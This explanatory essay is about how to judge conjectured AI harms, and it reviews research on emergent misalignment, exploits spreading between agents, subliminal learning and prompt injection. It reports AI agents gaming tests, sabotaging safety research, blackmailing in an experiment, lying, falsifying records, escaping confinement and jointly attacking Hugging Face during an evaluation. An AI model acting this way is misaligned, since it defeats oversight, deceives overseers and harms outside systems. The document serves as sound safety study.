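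Leaving out routes may be the most serious error, because the calculation looks complete without them. An analyst who thinks of only one of three independent routes will report 0.17 for a harm with a probability of 0.42. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) want analysts to examine alternative routes and shared weaknesses before claiming anything about overall risk. They also reject any universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, since different routes depend on different factors. For example, a person can do severe damage with a system that has hardly any autonomy.

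Another mistake is to judge a harm more likely because it is described in detail. Consider two predictions for next year. The first is that an assistant will leak a company's contract. The second is that an outsider will email the assistant a false compliance request, that the assistant will save it, and that three weeks later it will send the outsider a contract. The second may well seem more convincing because it is easier to picture, but it can't be more likely than the first, because it describes only one way the leak could happen. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. People who trace harms step by step are prone to it because the method rewards detail. The details help others find a weak step, but they aren't evidence that the harm will occur.

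### The case against speculation

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions in academic papers on AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't meet their criteria, they had 81 papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

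They found many papers that assumed machines would become conscious or autonomous without explaining how. The papers defined AGI poorly and often estimated when it would arrive. In one of them, Turchin gives human-level AI a 5% chance of appearing within a few years and assumes it will be an existential risk as soon as it exists. In the arithmetic above, that assumption gives the second step a probability of 1, and Turchin doesn't argue for it. Bareis and colleagues believe such figures look objective and so give their authors the authority of experts.

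Bareis and colleagues' most damaging finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, money, infrastructure and politics. Most simply assumed that AI would become more capable. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures described in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise, and that they draw attention away from present harms.

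This is a fair criticism of the papers they read, but it applies to less of AI safety than it may seem to. Their search terms included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so they selected papers about the most extreme scenarios. They also excluded work that wasn't peer-reviewed, although they cite an earlier finding that such work dominates this debate. Some researchers do provide the missing conditions. Shah and colleagues, for example, base their main assumption on the supply of computation, data and investment, though they say much less about who owns these resources.

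Bareis and colleagues don't want to end speculation either, and they credit it with freeing people from established patterns of thought. They want it to start from strong premises and respect material and social constraints. They also suggest asking who benefits from the attention a speculation receives. A company that sells email filters would gain from alarm about planted instructions, which is a good reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false.

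Grba is harsher, calling AI speculation "utterly frivolous but not harmless" and tracing much of it to science fiction, quasi-religious hopes and commercial interests. He argues that the arrival of AGI or of a superintelligent system would be a unique event, so nobody can check predictions of it against earlier cases. This is a serious problem for the last steps of an extinction scenario, but much less so for the early steps, because researchers can test those repeatedly, for example by planting an instruction in an assistant's memory a thousand times.

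Grba also argues that a speculative danger can inspire a remedy that is itself dangerous. His example is a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described constant surveillance of everyone as a possible protection against technologies that might destroy civilisation. Grba's point holds even if the danger is real, and the other tests don't cover it because they apply only to the conjecture. A modest remedy, such as recording where each saved note came from, needs far less evidence to justify it than a dangerous one.

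Much of the rest of Grba's case is about the views and motives of the people who speculate, and these can't settle whether a mechanism works. He also doubts that a program built to pursue a fixed goal would ever adopt domination as its purpose, but harm doesn't require such a purpose, as the example of the robot and the vase shows. Grba himself finds it plausible that engineers might irreversibly entrust critical tasks to powerful systems they can't adequately control.

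A milder criticism concerns how broadly people use the word "safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from a common definition in safety engineering, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and less severe ones, such as lower emotional wellbeing. They don't judge whether this is progress overall. The broader usage encourages a fuller view of risk and may push developers to say which harms they mean, but if everything is a safety issue, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

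Calling a conjectured problem a safety problem can make it seem urgent without evidence. Engineers treat a safety problem as urgent because they usually have some idea of how likely and how severe it is, but a conjecture can be given the same label without either estimate. Still, a broad definition of safety doesn't by itself make research speculative. Fearnley and Habli cite empirical work that links regular chatbot use, in some cases, to distress and overdependence. Those harms are recent additions to the concept of safety, yet the evidence for them is far more direct than the evidence for extinction.

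### A graded scale

The evidence for a conjecture can grow gradually, so a scale can describe it better than a yes or no. The following scale combines the tests above. It is not a published standard, and nobody has validated it.

| Grade | What someone must show | Example: the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanism stated | An account of every step, none of which contradicts what we know | The steps lead from an outsider's email to a misdirected contract |
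| 2. Components exist | Each technique and affordance in the account works somewhere today | Some assistants save notes, and some send email |
| 3. Combination being built | Someone is developing or selling a system that has them all | A company offers an assistant with both |
| 4. Effect shown in the laboratory | A test system produces the harm, or a harmless substitute for it | A test assistant saves the request and later copies in the outsider |
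| 5. Effect seen in use | A documented incident follows the same steps | A real contract reaches an outsider in this way |

The secretly loyal assistant doesn't reach grade 1 because nobody has described a mechanism for it. Goal drift was at grade 1 when Shah and colleagues deferred it, because they could describe how it might happen but thought powerful enough reasoning didn't exist yet.

A long scenario should get the grade of its weakest essential step. Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway, and that it is much easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could cause extinction. An extinction scenario might begin with a failure at grade 5 and end with steps at grade 1. Describing the whole scenario as observed would be misleading, but dismissing the opening failure as science fiction would be just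 as misleading.

Most conjectures at grades 1 and 2 are speculative because important steps still lack evidence. Accepted theory can sometimes support those steps instead. For example, the conflict between the fire system and the burglar alarm follows from their specifications, so proving it doesn't require installing both. Conjectures about language models more often need an experiment.

A grade describes the evidence, not how severe or common the harm would be. Altered images, for example, reached grade 4 early but posed little practical danger. A problem can also reach the grades out of order, as when Google's 2021 quota outage happened before anyone had written down the steps that led to it.

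How much evidence a conjecture needs depends on what someone proposes to do in response. A grade 1 conjecture can justify an afternoon's thought, and a grade 2 conjecture can justify a small experiment. At grade 3, it is reasonable to ask the builder for test results. The case for a law or a delayed release also depends on the harm that acting too early or too late could do. A conjecture can move from grade 2 to grade 3 without new research when a company announces a product that combines the components.

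## Testing a conjectured problem in the laboratory

A researcher can test a combination before any company sells it by building a version that can't hurt anyone. For an office assistant with memory and email, the researcher would invent the clients and contracts, and control an email address that stands in for an outsider's. If the assistant sends contracts to that address, the researcher has evidence of the danger. The conclusions this evidence supports depend on how the researcher got the assistant to send the contracts.

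### Three claims

The easiest claim to establish is that someone can produce the effect on purpose. A researcher might train an assistant to treat instructions in any email as if they came from its user, and then show that it leaks contracts. This proves that each step of the scenario can lead to the next, and it gives other researchers a faulty assistant to test remedies on. It doesn't show that a company would build such an assistant by accident.

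It is harder to show that the effect arises from ordinary training. To test this, the researcher trains the assistant much as a company would, perhaps by rewarding it when users are satisfied, and never rewards it for obeying outsiders. If it leaks contracts anyway, other developers have reason to check their own assistants.

The hardest claim to establish is that the effect arises in deployed systems. To support it, the researcher has to test a real product, with its filters and standing instructions, on the tasks people give it. Even this may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues note that some faults of AI agents, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

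Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what harm follows and why the model does it. They argue that researchers often claim to explain a behaviour when they have only recorded it. An experimenter should therefore say both how the system came about and which of these kinds of evidence the experiment provides.

### Building a model organism

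In AI safety research, a "model organism" is an AI model deliberately made to show a suspected problem so that researchers can study it. The term comes from biology. Biologists study species such as fruit flies because they are simple, breed quickly and share many mechanisms with other animals.

The researcher chooses a combination, writes down what should happen if the conjecture is right, and builds the smallest system that contains the combination. *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, describes a small environment for studying how reasoning models learn to cheat on tests. The environment contains only one opportunity to cheat, so there is little doubt about what the model exploited. However, results from such a small environment may not carry over to web agents or large software projects, as the paper acknowledges.

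The next step is to change one component at a time. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models by reinforcement learning, using another model to simulate users' satisfaction. Half the users in each setting would reward harmful encouragement, such as being told to start smoking. Larger models exploited these users less when acting as a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice (+0.81).

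To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the advice setting in stages. They made the assistant a therapist, then added explicit descriptions of vulnerable users, then removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. The therapist role alone broke the link between size and exploitation, but the results came close to those of the original therapy setting only after the last change. Since each stage kept the earlier changes, we can't tell what removing the differences in writing would have done by itself.

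Controls are just as important, because almost any further training can disturb a model. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and about 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of 6% after training on sinister material would therefore be little evidence that the sinister content caused the misalignment. The scoring method can matter even more. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judging models and cut-offs, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

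If the effect persists through these checks, the researcher can make the training more realistic by removing hints and artificial rewards. An effect that disappears as soon as the hints are removed is less urgent than one that remains.

### Isolating an interaction

To show that two components are dangerous together, a researcher has to test the system with neither component, with each alone and with both. Statisticians call this a factorial design.

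Take the outsider's planted request for copies of all future contracts. Some versions of the assistant have memory, and some can send email themselves, while the others leave the user to check and send each contract. The researcher runs 1,000 trials of each version and counts how often a contract reaches someone who shouldn't have it. These rates are invented:

| | User sends the email | Assistant sends the email |
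|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 1% | 2% |
| **Memory** | 3% | 30% |

Memory alone adds two percentage points to the basic rate of 1%, and sending email alone adds one. If the effects simply added up, the assistant with both would leak 4% of contracts. It leaks 30%, so the interaction is

30 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 26 percentage points

With 1,000 trials of each version, the margin of error is about three points either way, so chance can't explain the result. The result also holds if we expect the effects to multiply rather than add. Memory alone triples the basic rate and email alone doubles it, so multiplying the two would predict a rate of only 6%.

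A company that tested memory and email separately would conclude that each was nearly harmless. If it instead started with the complete assistant and removed one feature at a time, it would overestimate each feature's individual effect. Removing memory would cut the rate by 28 points and removing email would cut it by 27, a total of 55, even though adding both features raises the rate by only 29. Testing all four combinations is necessary to see that the increase comes almost entirely from having both features together.

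Testing every combination of three components takes eight versions, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,024. Researchers therefore usually test every combination only for a few components they already suspect.

### From exploiting tests to wider misbehaviour

A language model that learns to program by reinforcement learning can earn its reward by making the tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to do this also misbehaved in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when a narrow fault leads to broad misbehaviour like this.

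MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by adding a sentence or two to the model's instructions during training, telling it that exploiting the tests was acceptable. Models given these instructions still exploited the tests, so the wider misbehaviour seems to depend on what the model associates with cheating, and not just on the cheating itself. Eshuijs and colleagues object that the study used closed models and reported few details of the training, which makes it hard to reproduce.

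Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They took 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that a correct program would fail, but left loopholes and hinted at them in the instructions. They trained the model five times per condition, including a control with the loopholes closed. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to exploit the tests, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. The permissive instructions again prevented the wider misbehaviour, although Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from them.

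Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploitation as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to approve of exploitation and defended this view in debate. But once it had learned to exploit the tests, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't seen the documents. Average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

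Jose and Stastny's two ranges don't overlap, but they come from only nine runs. There are 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of four and five, so the probability that chance alone would separate the groups this completely is 1 in 126, or 0.008. This is the strongest result the comparison could give. Anyone who had questioned the model before the reinforcement learning would have expected the documents to help.

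They also ran a real version of the two-by-two experiment. In some documents, models that exploit tests were described as favouring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers based on an act's results. The documents and the reinforcement learning together made the model much more consequentialist, but neither did so alone.

These studies give good evidence that researchers can produce the effect on purpose, and that exploitation causes it. They provide less evidence about ordinary training. Anthropic's researchers came closer to ordinary training by using environments from the company's own production training, but they too gave the models information about the loopholes. Jose and Stastny departed further from ordinary training by making honest success impossible. They also used only one model and one set of problems, so the size of the effect with other models and problems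 is unknown.

### Exploits that spread between agents

A group of agents can behave in ways that none of its members does alone. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites research in which populations of language-model agents developed a shared bias that individual agents didn't have. It also points out that observing such a pattern doesn't identify the conditions that produce it, so researchers need experiments to find them.

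In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that exploit tests can pass the habit on to other agents. To make two such agents, they trained small open models on synthetic documents about the testing software, then rewarded them for passing tests that certain tricks could fool. They counted a program as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed these tests and failed a stricter check that the tricks couldn't fool.

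They then showed 14 other models some of these agents' programs for different problems, as if a teammate had written them. In other trials, the models also got feedback from failed tests, or followed a plan that the exploiting agent had written. These are some of the results for one of the two agents:

| Model | Shown ten programs | Shown ten programs, then given feedback | Given a plan and feedback |
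|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.9% |

The middle column covers only problems that the model failed at first, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. When the plans came from an ordinary model, there were almost no exploits. Agents given only the documents, or only the reinforcement learning, also spread almost no exploits through their programs. Presumably an agent must both know an exploit and have learned to use it before others can copy it.

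Hu and colleagues also worked out when exploits would multiply as programs pass from agent to agent. Suppose a small fraction *x* of the programs in circulation are exploits and each agent sees *k* programs. The chance that it sees one exploit is then about *kx*. If it copies the trick with probability *θ*, new exploits appear at a rate of about *kθx*, while agents that see no exploits pass the tests at a rate *u*. Each step therefore multiplies the fraction of exploits by roughly

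*R* = *kθ* ÷ *u*

For example, suppose each agent sees five programs and has a 10% chance of copying a trick. If the agent passes 80% of the problems without exploits, *R* is about 0.6 and the exploits die out. If it passes only 25%, *R* is 2 and the exploits double at each step while they are rare. In the experiments, honest solutions did dilute the exploits on the full set of problems. On problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro usually found hard, one trick became more common along the chain even after the original agent had left, as comments justifying it became more persuasive.

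The models that copied the tricks were ordinary released models, so this result is harder to dismiss than one about specially trained models alone. But the researchers deliberately made the agents that started the spread and used tests they knew how to fool, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a real team of agents includes such a member or has tests that weak.

### Contrived scenarios and human motives

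*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of unwanted goals by an AI system, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan, but didn't check how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace systematically recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

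Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, but people seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise missing controls, vague theories and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models without enough evidence.

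Summerfield and colleagues object to contrived prompts because a model's behavior may seem menacing only because of the story it is given. In one experiment, a model playing a company's assistant blackmailed an employee, but the experimenters had blocked other ways to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. This test has the same structure as some alarming experiments, but nobody will see a threat to humanity if the model wavers.

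Some experimenters had already limited their claims. In a study of a model that made an illegal trade and lied about it, they called the result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how often such behavior would happen. Summerfield and colleagues think this caution is reasonable, but observe that later papers and news reports cite such results as stronger evidence than they are.

Summerfield and colleagues also answer objections they expected from experimenters. One is that models improve so fast that a study with every possible control may appear too late. They accept that early publication is sometimes justified, but think the field now favours speed too much. Another objection is that the possible harm is so grave that researchers should accept weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues respond that the stakes shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of whether an effect is real.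 Gupta and colleagues take a similar view, but add that preliminary evidence can justify monitoring and further tests.

The experimenters argue more convincingly that a dangerous ability is a risk even if a model uses it only on instruction. Summerfield and colleagues consider this much less worrying, since people can tell an obedient model what to do. But an office assistant also reads messages from outsiders, and an obedient one may follow instructions in them. The danger in that combination comes from following instructions, so explaining it doesn't require attributing a motive to the model.

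The criticism applies more to some of the newer experiments than to others. Hu and colleagues' main measure is whether a program fools the tests, which requires no judgement about what a model wants. Jose and Stastny rely more on invented scenarios, including a version of the blackmail story, and on another model's judgements of the results. Their main findings held when they left out the blackmail scenario, so the findings don't depend on that one story.

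### Why a negative result is weak evidence

An assistant that leaks nothing in 100 trials may still be unsafe. If its true leak rate is 3%, it has about a 5% chance of passing this test. At a 3% leak rate, a company that received 1,000 planted requests a year would have about 30 contracts leaked.

More trials can lower that limit, but only for the model and setting tested. Anyone who had shown the exploiting agent's programs only to Llama 3.3 70B would have wrongly concluded that the habit doesn't spread, because it did spread through the plans. GPT-5.5 almost never copied an exploit on its first attempt, but did so in about a quarter of the cases where it failed and received feedback.

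Later models may also succeed where earlier ones couldn't. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can mean a model was unable to recognise or carry out a trick, rather than unwilling. But the risk doesn't always grow with ability. Claude Opus 5 copied far fewer exploits from the ten programs than Claude Opus 4.7 did, so a researcher can't simply extend a trend from older models to newer ones.

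Further training can also reveal a problem. In Eshuijs and colleagues' therapy setting, three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) initially treated vulnerable users no differently from others. After the same reinforcement learning, their behaviour diverged widely, and the smallest of the three became more exploitative than two even smaller models. Tests on the models before this training had given no useful warning of these results.

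A negative result is more informative if the researcher also instructs the model to produce the effect. If the model fails when instructed, the test has shown only that this model lacks the ability, and someone should repeat the test when a stronger model appears. If the model produces the effect only when instructed, the researcher has better reason to think that the combination is safe for now, at least under the conditions of the test.

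## What was foreseen and what was missed

A laboratory test can confirm a conjecture only after someone has thought of it. We can judge how often people think of the right ones by comparing early warnings with later events. For each problem, it helps to know the combination involved, the first clear warning, the first demonstration, the first real incident and the lead time between recognising the problem and its first serious harm.

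### Reward exploitation

Reinforcement learning becomes risky when an agent can influence how its work is scored. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. Others had raised the idea earlier, but this version was clear enough to test. The same year, a program learning a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still uses the boat as its example.

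For years, such cheating did little damage outside games and coding tests. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had begun to exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. They worried that a dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release, but the harm five months later came from an evaluation itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated how the agents had behaved and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

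In the evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up. They were supposed to work alone, but one left a request for help where others could read it, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the same location as a message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

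The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how they had obtained the codes, but the agents believed it would, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn more about the scoring program. The attack didn't improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things that probably none would have managed alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined it, although some refused because they considered it unethical.

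*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) had given a similar warning 17 months earlier, that groups of agents could "combine or collude to develop dangerous capabilities or goals" that no single agent had. It cited related work going back to 2006, so the idea wasn't new. It also noted that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and recommended testing groups of agents for collusion and for overriding safeguards.

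The three types of failure that Hammond and colleagues distinguish in groups of agents fit the incident only partly. They are miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion in competitive settings, such as markets, where people don't want agents to cooperate. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and weren't competitors, and nobody had meant them to interact. "Emergent agency", one of seven risk factors they also list, fits better. It covers new goals or abilities that arise when harmless systems are combined.

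The incident came about in a more specific way than the warning described. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and it believes that this behavior carried over to agents without communication tools. If so, a technique meant for teams of agents caused a problem in agents that were supposed to work alone. The problem also depended on the software and standing instructions around the model. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with those it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

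More specific warnings came shortly before the breach. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it shouldn't have had. By 4 July, the agents' activity had taken down an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the board, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) therefore describes a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI had at least 17 months' notice of the general problem and about six weeks' notice of this form of it.

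The details may still change. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused mainly on the week from 7 to 13 July, and didn't check OpenAI's own report. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

### Hidden instructions in retrieved text

The office assistant that obeys a planted email is an example of prompt injection. Programmers showed in September 2022 that text supplied by a user could override a developer's instructions to a language model. In February 2023, security researchers demonstrated the more dangerous form on working systems, in which the instruction is in a web page or message that the assistant retrieves. This form came from combining a language model with retrieval, and the danger grew as companies added tools that could send data elsewhere.

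In June 2025, researchers disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft's office assistant leak company data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. This makes the warning's lead time at least 28 months, though the date of the first serious theft is hard to establish because victims may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. The warning was unusually good because it named the technique, the affordance and the steps, and anyone could check it immediately.

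### Emergent misalignment

By contrast, no theory seems to have predicted emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported it in February 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security weakness. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice.

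*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions, whereas the original model gave none. The rate reached about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the training examples seem to reveal.

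Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to a summary by team member Owain Evans that Boing Boing (2025) reproduced. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called the exercise "a little survey" and said he knew of no earlier argument that predicted the effect.

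This survey is better evidence than most claims about what people expected, because the participants answered before they knew which results were real. But they rated surprise rather than probability, so we can't tell whether they would have given the result a 1% chance or a 20% chance. Another limitation is that the team that made the discovery also ran the survey.

Gupta and colleagues doubt that every reported case shows the same thing. Besides the model trained on odd aesthetic preferences, they trained one on crude but harmless preferences, and about 4.5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Other researchers had reported only 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. Higher rates are harder to explain as a side effect of fine-tuning in general. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports material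 each gave 1,344 answers, of which 27% to 35% were misaligned. Those rates are much higher than the one Gupta and colleagues found, although the questions and scoring differed.

A version of the problem has since appeared by accident. Evans describes internal models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure dangerous abilities. The models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, though he reports no harm from this. Theorists missed the problem, but laboratory researchers found it at least 20 months before any publicly known serious harm.

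### Subliminal learning

Developers often use distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026; first released in July 2025) found that the student can pick up traits that the outputs don't mention. The researchers told a teacher to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

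In another experiment, the researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, after removing 34 with bad associations, such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned. When a student was trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, about 8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for controls. The effect occurred only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Showing a model the numbers without training it on them had no effect.

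Cloud and colleagues also proved that something like this has to happen under certain conditions. The idea is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A small step towards those outputs changes the student's parameters in the direction *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ. The overlap between the two changes is

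Δ · *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Unless the overlap is exactly zero, which is rare, the student moves closer and picks up some of what the teacher learned. The argument doesn't work if the student starts from different parameters. It also covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be after full training.

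The mathematics is simple enough that someone could have worked it out years earlier. Cloud and colleagues also cite older research in which networks learned from patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers could have reached the finding by combining separate literatures, as Swanson did with fish oil. The 2020 lists wouldn't have helped much. They have no category for distillation, and the closest safety issue they include is data poisoning, which is a form of attack, whereas a developer can pass on a trait with no attacker involved.

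### Dangers that were overrated or changed form

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have been largely right to doubt the practical danger of altered images, at least for cars, since no serious crash is publicly known to have resulted from one. The danger returned as prompt injection. Research on altered images also proved useful for other work, producing some of the older findings about meaningless patterns that Cloud and colleagues cite.

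The trolley dilemma is the question of whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone. Philosophers and psychologists wrote a great deal about it in the 2010s, and the 2020 list of safety issues includes moral dilemmas. In practice, accidents have more often come from failures of perception. In the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, the software detected a woman crossing the road but didn't identify her as a pedestrian, so it couldn't have weighed her life against anyone else's. The ethical question still arises in more ordinary decisions, such as how much room a car should leave a cyclist when this brings it closer to oncoming traffic.

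The dates for all seven cases are as follows.

| Combination and problem | First clear warning | First demonstration | First real incident | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in an agent that can influence its score: reward exploitation | 2016: a robot may switch off its camera | 2016: the racing boat | July 2026: Hugging Face, after lesser cases | About 10 years |
| Language model with retrieval: hidden instructions | September 2022; for retrieved text, February 2023 | Same dates | June 2025: flaw in a widely used assistant, with no known victims | At least 28 months |
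| Many agents with access to a shared service: unsanctioned coordination | February 2025, with earlier forms | 2020: pricing programs in a simulated market | July 2026: Hugging Face | At least 17 months |
| Narrow fine-tuning of an assistant: emergent misalignment | None known before the experiment | February 2025 | Unintended misalignment inside Anthropic, with no reported harm | 20 months so far |
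| Distillation from a model with the same origin: subliminal learning | None known before the experiment | July 2025 | None known | 15 months so far |
| Neural network recognising road signs: small perturbations | 2013, for images in general | 2013 | No serious crash known | Not applicable |
| Car that replaces its driver: trolley dilemmas | 2010s | Thought experiments and surveys | None known | Not applicable |

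The Hugging Face incident appears twice, so the table contains fewer independent successes than it seems to.

### Scoring the gaps flagged in 2020

In 2020, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommended considering confinement for dialoguers and three other system types. The systems that escaped their limits in July 2026 were agents, which then formed a swarm. The 2020 recommendation on confinement did not include either type.

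Taken literally, the suggestion was wrong, though it correctly identified where the danger would come from. It relied on the assumption that a dialogue system would remain one, but the agents were built on language models, which many people first met as dialogue systems. Developers added tools and trained the models to work for longer, and systems that had only talked became able to act.

The other gaps had mixed results.

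| Gap flagged in 2020 | What happened later | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with safe exploration and side effects | Agents disabled an OpenAI service after weeks of unsanctioned activity that began in training | Right about the danger, though research already existed |
| Reinforcement learning with problem shift | Habits from training seem to have carried over to ExploitGym | Right |
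| Scalable supervision and value alignment beyond reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on examples caused emergent misalignment | Right about value alignment |
| Adversarial attacks beyond neural networks | Attacks spread to new types of system, but the targets were still neural networks | Wrong so far |
| Probabilistic and evolutionary methods | No comparable incident is known | Wrong so far |
| More issues for system types other than agents | Almost any new problem would count | Too broad to score |
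| Confinement for dialoguers and three other types | Models that began as dialoguers escaped as agents | Partly right |

If we count confinement as a success, four of the six gaps that can be scored turned out to matter. We can't tell whether this is impressive without knowing how many other pairs would have done equally well. A modern agent can combine neural networks, reinforcement learning, language processing, information retrieval and planning, which are five of the 14 techniques on the 2020 list. If half of all pairs would look important by now, choosing six at random would yield at least four successes about a third of the time.

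The 2020 researchers also reported, outside their list of gaps, that dialogue systems were less prominent in media articles about AI safety than in those about AI generally. They suggested that the public might worry less than experts about harm from conversation. Their advice to pay attention to the systems most likely to enter wide use, such as personal assistants, proved more useful than any single gap they listed.

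### Does a taxonomy cover later incidents?

Another way to score a taxonomy is to check whether later incidents fit its categories. The Hugging Face incident fits several schemes. It involves confinement and reward problems from the 2020 list, and it could count as collusion, emergent agency or a failure of multi-agent security under Hammond and colleagues' scheme. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a malfunction and cyberattacks as malicious use, in separate sections. The incident belongs partly to both, because agents carried out a cyberattack that no person had ordered.

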